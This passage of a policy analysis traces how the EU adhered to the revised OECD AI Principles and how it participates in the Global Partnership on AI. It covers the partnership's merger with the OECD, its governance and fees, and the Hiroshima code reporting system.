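The Commission could have sought adherence in 2019, and part of the reason it did so in 2024 may be that it had begun to seek adherence to OECD Recommendations more often. The "A" items of 29 April also included the EU's adherence to the OECD Recommendation on state-owned enterprises. By February 2025 the EU had adhered to two more on competition policy, and the Commission was reviewing older ones that it had not sought to join when the OECD adopted them. The EU's adherence to the AI Principles is therefore weaker evidence of a special attachment to them than it would be if it were the only one.

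### A heavier procedure in 2025

The Council of the European Union handled a comparable text differently the following year. The Council of Europe was preparing a recommendation on equality and AI, which was also non-binding. The EU Council drew up a formal legal act for it, the *Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025). Its legal basis includes Article 218(9) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which governs the positions the EU takes in international bodies when their acts have legal effects.

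Under the draft decision of November 2025, the EU would not object to the recommendation as long as nobody added measures that conflicted with the AI Act's duties on companies or went beyond them. The member states would express this position jointly because they all belong to the Council of Europe and the EU does not, whereas the Commission made the declaration at the OECD.

The EU Council justified the formal decision by arguing that a non-binding recommendation could still be "capable of producing legal effects". It cited two provisions of the AI Act, on technical standards and on codes of practice for general-purpose AI, that let international work influence how the EU applies the law. That argument seems to fit the OECD Recommendation at least as well, because the Act contains much of the OECD's definition. Timing may explain the difference. In April 2024 the AI Act was not yet in force,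 so neither provision could give the OECD text any effect. The OECD committee had also already settled the wording of the Recommendation the EU was joining, whereas in 2025 the EU was setting its position before the adoption. The EU Council's secretariat did not discuss legal effects in its 2024 note, so this explanation is a guess.

### The EU's part in the drafting

The Working Party on AI Governance developed the report to ministers and the draft amendments, and the EU has had a seat on its bureau. A Global Partnership on AI concept note of 26 June 2024 lists the bureau's 14 members, including the EU, Germany, Slovenia, Japan and the United States (GPAI, 2024). Slovakia chaired the working party. The list dates from almost eight weeks after ministers adopted the revision and does not show when the EU took its seat. If the EU already had the seat during the review, the Commission could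 help set the agenda as well as comment on drafts.

There is no record of what the Commission did with that opportunity. The OECD does not attribute any amendment to a delegation in its accounts of the 2019 drafting and the 2024 revision. In its 2025 note on competition, the Commission wrote that the EU had "actively participated in the drafting" of the Recommendation in question, but the EU Council's 2024 note on AI has no such sentence. The omission may mean little, since the secretariat was only summarising a longer Commission paper. DG CONNECT probably prepared the file, as the department in charge of AI policy, but the 2024 note refers only to "the Commission" and does not name a department.

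### Adherents and the next review

Saudi Arabia adhered in June 2025. The Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) put the number of Adherents from outside the OECD's 38 members at ten, for a total of 48 including the EU. The OECD's overview page still listed 47 in July 2026, apparently without counting Saudi Arabia.

The Digital Policy Committee must report on the Recommendation again by 3 May 2029, five years after the revision, and at least every ten years after that. The 2029 report will be the first to cover the EU as an Adherent.

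## The Global Partnership on AI, from the EU's founding membership to integration with the OECD

Two months after the EU adhered to the revised Principles, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) merged with the OECD's work on AI. The EU had been a member of GPAI since its launch in 2020 and remained one in the merged body, where it has rights that it lacks in the OECD's ordinary work.

### From a scientific panel to a partnership

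GPAI began as a Canadian and French plan for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and President Emmanuel Macron announced the panel in June 2018, and their governments presented its mandate that December, according to *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, a launch notice reprinted by the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore. The panel was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments.

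When Canada and France proposed the panel to G7 leaders at Biarritz in August 2019, the United States was the only member that did not support it. *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, explains that Canada and France saw the panel as a check on the American market-led approach to AI. The Trump administration joined in 2020, partly to shape the new body and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. Brookings attributes the body's new name to the administration's wish to avoid any association with climate change. The administration also supported using the OECD AI Principles as the foundation and placing the secretariat at the OECD, which Macron had already announced in October 2019.

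The partnership started work on 15 June 2020 with 14 countries and the EU as founding members. The EU's membership was not yet formal. A footnote to its name in GPAI's *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reads "Formal accession process ongoing", and that process took another eight months. On 10 February 2021 the member states' envoys decided to consult governments in writing. The Council of the European Union's *Signature of the Letter of Intent for the European Union to join* (2021) gave the governments until noon on 15 February to answer yes or no. All of them agreed that the Commission should sign the letter, according to the Council's *End of written procedure* (2021). Neither notice mentions DG CONNECT.

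The founding statement tied GPAI to the values in the OECD Recommendation, so the EU endorsed those values through GPAI almost four years before it adhered to the Recommendation itself. GPAI's rules later allowed members to commit either to the Recommendation or to an annex that copied its principles word for word. Under the second option, the EU could belong to GPAI without adhering to the Recommendation.

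### Two centres and a hosted secretariat

GPAI's founders wanted to close the gap between theory and practice by supporting research and pilot projects. Experts from companies, universities, governments and civil society worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Their first joint task was to study how AI could help respond to COVID-19. Support centres in Montreal and Paris organised the experts' work, and Japan later added a third in Tokyo. The OECD provided the secretariat.

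Ministers sat on the GPAI Council, which had the final say on everything, including membership. A Steering Committee of five government and six non-government representatives carried out the ministers' decisions, according to GPAI's FAQ. Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), an Executive Council assessed applicant countries, taking the Steering Committee's views into account. It also appointed the experts. Each member could nominate up to three, according to IndiaAI, an Indian government portal, and other specialists could put themselves forward.

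The EU therefore had a seat among the ministers and could send experts to the working groups. It was not on the Steering Committee in June 2024, when India, Japan, Serbia, the United Kingdom and the United States held the government seats. The EU's influence on GPAI's daily work was probably modest.

### Why GPAI struggled

Brookings traces many of GPAI's difficulties to the two original centres. Because they oversaw nearly all the substantive work, other governments felt that Canada and France controlled the partnership. The arrangement also made fundraising harder, since governments can rarely fund another government's centre. GPAI had attracted members with the expectation that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind. The resulting uncertainty led to frequent staff turnover.

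Members and experts also disagreed about what GPAI was for. Many experts joined expecting to recommend policy. The United States and some large European countries insisted that governments should make policy in bodies such as the OECD and the European Commission, and that GPAI should supply practical tools. Brookings blames this confusion for the experts' frustration and "a dearth of useful outputs". The OECD's own expert network meanwhile helped produce a scheme for classifying AI systems and a method for tracking AI incidents.

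This account suggests that the Commission had little to gain from a stronger GPAI. When it received permission to join in February 2021, it was two months from proposing the AI Act and did not need another body to write norms.

The commentary is more convincing about GPAI's structure than about its results. It contains no inventory of GPAI's reports and no evidence of who used them, so the "dearth" is a judgement by a supporter of the merger. It also describes GPAI's growth from 15 to 29 members in four years, with Argentina, Brazil and Senegal among the newcomers, as a diplomatic achievement. That growth shows that governments wanted to join, but the experts may still have produced little.

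### The hosting agreement runs out

Canada, France and the OECD had arranged the secretariat through a memorandum of understanding that ended in December 2023. Members tried and failed to negotiate a new one during 2023, so they extended the existing arrangement by six months, to 30 June 2024. GPAI gave no reason for the failure in its June 2024 concept note, though the money problems Brookings describes are a plausible one.

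A small working group, at first of 18 members, met five times between January and May to find a lasting solution. It put two options to the Executive Council on 7 March:

- keep GPAI's structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD;
- create a joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name.

The Executive Council chose the joint body that day. Leaving would have preserved GPAI's independence, but it would also have kept the structure that had caused much of the trouble and required members to build a secretariat in under four months. The choice was still awkward because ministers had promised in their 2023 declaration to strengthen GPAI's "unique and independent identity". They recalled that promise in the declaration announcing the merger, published by India's Press Information Bureau.

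Members spent June clarifying the role of the support centres, equal treatment and control of the budget. The Executive Council approved the text on 26 June and gave ministers until 28 June to comment, with silence counting as consent. The hosting arrangement expired two days later. GPAI did not name the 18 members of the working group or the member that asked for the late clarifications, so the EU's part in the design is unknown.

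### The integrated partnership

India, which chaired GPAI, announced the merger at a summit in New Delhi on 3-4 July 2024. OECD (2024) put the membership at 44 countries: the OECD's 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The EU is a member in addition to these 44 countries.

The concept note set up four bodies:

- The Plenary includes all members and meets at least twice a year. It decides by consensus on the work programme, on reports and on new members. Business, trade unions, civil society and the technical community take part as observers.
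- The Steering Group prepares the Plenary's decisions, meeting about once a month, but takes none itself.
- The GPAI Council brings ministers together, normally once a year, to set the general direction. Its chair is expected to pay for the meeting.
- A single expert community replaces GPAI's experts group and the OECD's network. It has more than 500 specialists.

The OECD secretariat now coordinates the experts' work, which the support centres used to control. The centres kept seats on the Steering Group and may run their own projects under a related brand after members have had three weeks to comment. A report that carries the GPAI name has to go through the Plenary, usually once as an outline and again as a finished text.

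Most of the partnership's money now comes from the OECD's core budget for AI. Members that do not contribute to that budget pay EUR 20,000 a year, down from the EUR 54,000 that each GPAI member used to contribute to the secretariat. If all 29 earlier members had paid in full, they would have raised about EUR 1.6 million a year, in addition to what Canada, France and Japan spent on their own centres. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least USD 5 million to 7 million. After the merger, the six countries outside the OECD owed only EUR 120,000 in total, so the partnership hardly depends on the fee.

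It is unclear whether the EU pays. The concept note's rule seems to cover the EU, because its payments to the OECD are voluntary. However, the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* presents the EUR 20,000 as a condition for countries that want to join, and the EU is not a country and is already a member.

### What equal footing gives the EU

Under the concept note, "equal footing" means that members are treated alike in discussions and decisions, whether or not they belong to the OECD. Countries such as India had the most obvious interest in this, but it also helps the EU, which has no vote in the OECD's ordinary work. The Plenary decides by consensus, so a participant on equal footing can hold up a decision by withholding its agreement.

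The EU can also chair the partnership, though it has not yet done so. Each year the Plenary chooses a chair or co-chairs from among the member countries "and the EU", and whoever holds the post also leads the Steering Group and the ministers' meeting. India and Slovakia shared the chair in late 2024, followed by Serbia and Slovakia in 2025 and Singapore and Korea in 2026.

The EU joined the first Steering Group as a member of the bureau of the Working Party on AI Governance, since all bureau members transferred to it. The OECD still describes the Steering Group as open to interested countries and the EU.

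The EU may not be a fully equal member of GPAI. The OECD's current list of GPAI members marks the EU with an asterisk and a note that it takes part under Supplementary Protocol No. 1, the 1960 text that is the basis for its ordinary OECD status. The OECD's *The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI)*, an older page, lists the EU simply as one of 25 members. The EU helped found GPAI as an independent body, but it may now formally be a participant under the OECD's general rules.

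A December 2024 meeting in Belgrade suggests that the other members still treat the EU's consent as necessary. Ministers there agreed on a declaration about GPAI's future work, but one delegation needed time for internal approval. According to the meeting record by GPAI (2025), the chair ruled that the text would count as adopted only when every delegation had finished its procedures. The record does not name the delegation, but *Begovic* (2024), a report by the Serbian news agency Tanjug, identifies it as the EU. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2024) confirms that the EU member states approved the text on 19 December. The Government of Serbia's *Belgrade Ministerial Declaration on Artificial Intelligence adopted* then announced that 44 member states and the EU had consented.

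GPAI had announced the merger in New Delhi, five months before the Belgrade meeting, without waiting for the EU's endorsement. The request for that endorsement dates from 4 July, during the summit, according to the Austrian Parliament's database entry *Information to the Council and request to endorse* (2024). Member states approved it on 26 July, three weeks after the announcement, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2024). The Commission informed them earlier for Belgrade. The Austrian Parliament's *Note on the Commission's intention to negotiate and endorse the Declaration* (2024) is dated 18 November, two weeks before ministers met. The Commission negotiates for the EU in GPAI, but it cannot commit the EU on the spot as a national minister often can.

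Members are also on an equal footing only within the partnership. The Plenary approves GPAI's budget, but the OECD Council adopts the overall OECD budget that includes it, and only the Council can amend the AI Principles.

Different parts of the EU's administration share the work. Emanuele Giaufret, the EU's ambassador to Serbia, headed its delegation at the Belgrade ministerial meeting. OECD's *2024 GPAI Summit Serbia* lists Lucilla Sioli, the director of DG CONNECT's AI Office, as a speaker at the event. Juha Heikkilä, another DG CONNECT official, works on the international side of the EU's AI strategy and belongs to the OECD's expert group on AI futures, according to OECD's *Juha Heikkilä* profile. DG CONNECT thus supplies expertise, but the member states were responsible for the approvals of 2021 and 2024.

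### GPAI since the merger

GPAI now has 46 member countries, plus the EU. The newest are Malta and Saudi Arabia, which ministers welcomed at their meeting in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. Half of the 46 countries are EU states. The other four EU states, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus and Romania, are represented only through the EU's seat.

Brookings expected the merger to give members more control, a dependable budget and a direct route from GPAI's research to OECD policy. The new rules provide the first two almost automatically. The Plenary has also kept to its timetable, holding its first meeting in November 2024 and its fifth in June 2026.

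It is harder to show that GPAI itself has become more productive. In their February 2026 summary, the co-chairs listed the partnership's main projects, including a tracker of national AI policies, a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, data on computing capacity and investment, and a policy toolkit for countries outside the membership, described as a "co-creation" with them (GPAI, 2026). The OECD was already tracking policies and collecting tools before the merger, so GPAI's name appears on more useful work partly because it is now also used for the OECD's work. The three centres reported on pilots, challenges and work with young people, a much smaller role than running all the expert groups.

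The partnership's new output includes OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), published under its label in September. The report draws on interviews with organisations that build or use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It is close to what governments originally wanted from GPAI, which was evidence from practice that policymakers can use.

The merger lowered the share of members from outside the OECD from 21% (six of GPAI's 29 members) to 14% (six of 44 countries). Two more such countries have since joined, raising the share to 17%, but both are high-income, while the 2024 declaration promised a particular focus on low- and middle-income countries. The need for consensus among so many governments can also block proposals. In Belgrade, a proposal to cite UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics failed because not all members agreed.

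### The Hiroshima reports and the AI Act

The partnership's projects also include a reporting system for companies that develop advanced AI. During Japan's G7 presidency in 2023, the G7 issued a voluntary code of conduct for these companies, known as the Hiroshima code, with 11 actions on matters such as testing and security. The G7 then asked the OECD for a way to track what companies were doing to follow the code. The OECD launched a public questionnaire for this purpose in February 2025.

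Organisations published 25 reports that year. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, the OECD simplified the form in May 2026, mainly to attract smaller companies and to cover AI agents, and received 31 reports between June and September. The questions cover seven themes, from risk evaluation to the labelling of AI-made content. Several now combine tick boxes with space for explanation, so that readers can compare companies. Companies still write the reports themselves and participation is voluntary, so careful companies are probably overrepresented.

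The French AI safety centre CeSIA compared the new form with the AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in June 2026. *Bridging frameworks*, an OECD post on the results, reports that 80% of the questions cover topics that are also in the EU rules, and that 58% of these show strong or partial alignment. That is about 46% of all the questions, and "partial" may include large differences. The overlap mainly helps companies that have already prepared evidence for the AI Act, which they can reuse in their Hiroshima reports. A voluntary report does not discharge a legal duty. The system gives the Commission a way to make the kind of information covered by EU rules visible in countries where those rules do not apply.

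The Commission has also sought stricter oversight outside GPAI. On 22 September 2026, it joined leaders and ministers from 21 countries in calling for mandatory testing of the most advanced models before release and asking UN members to consider a new supervisory body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign.
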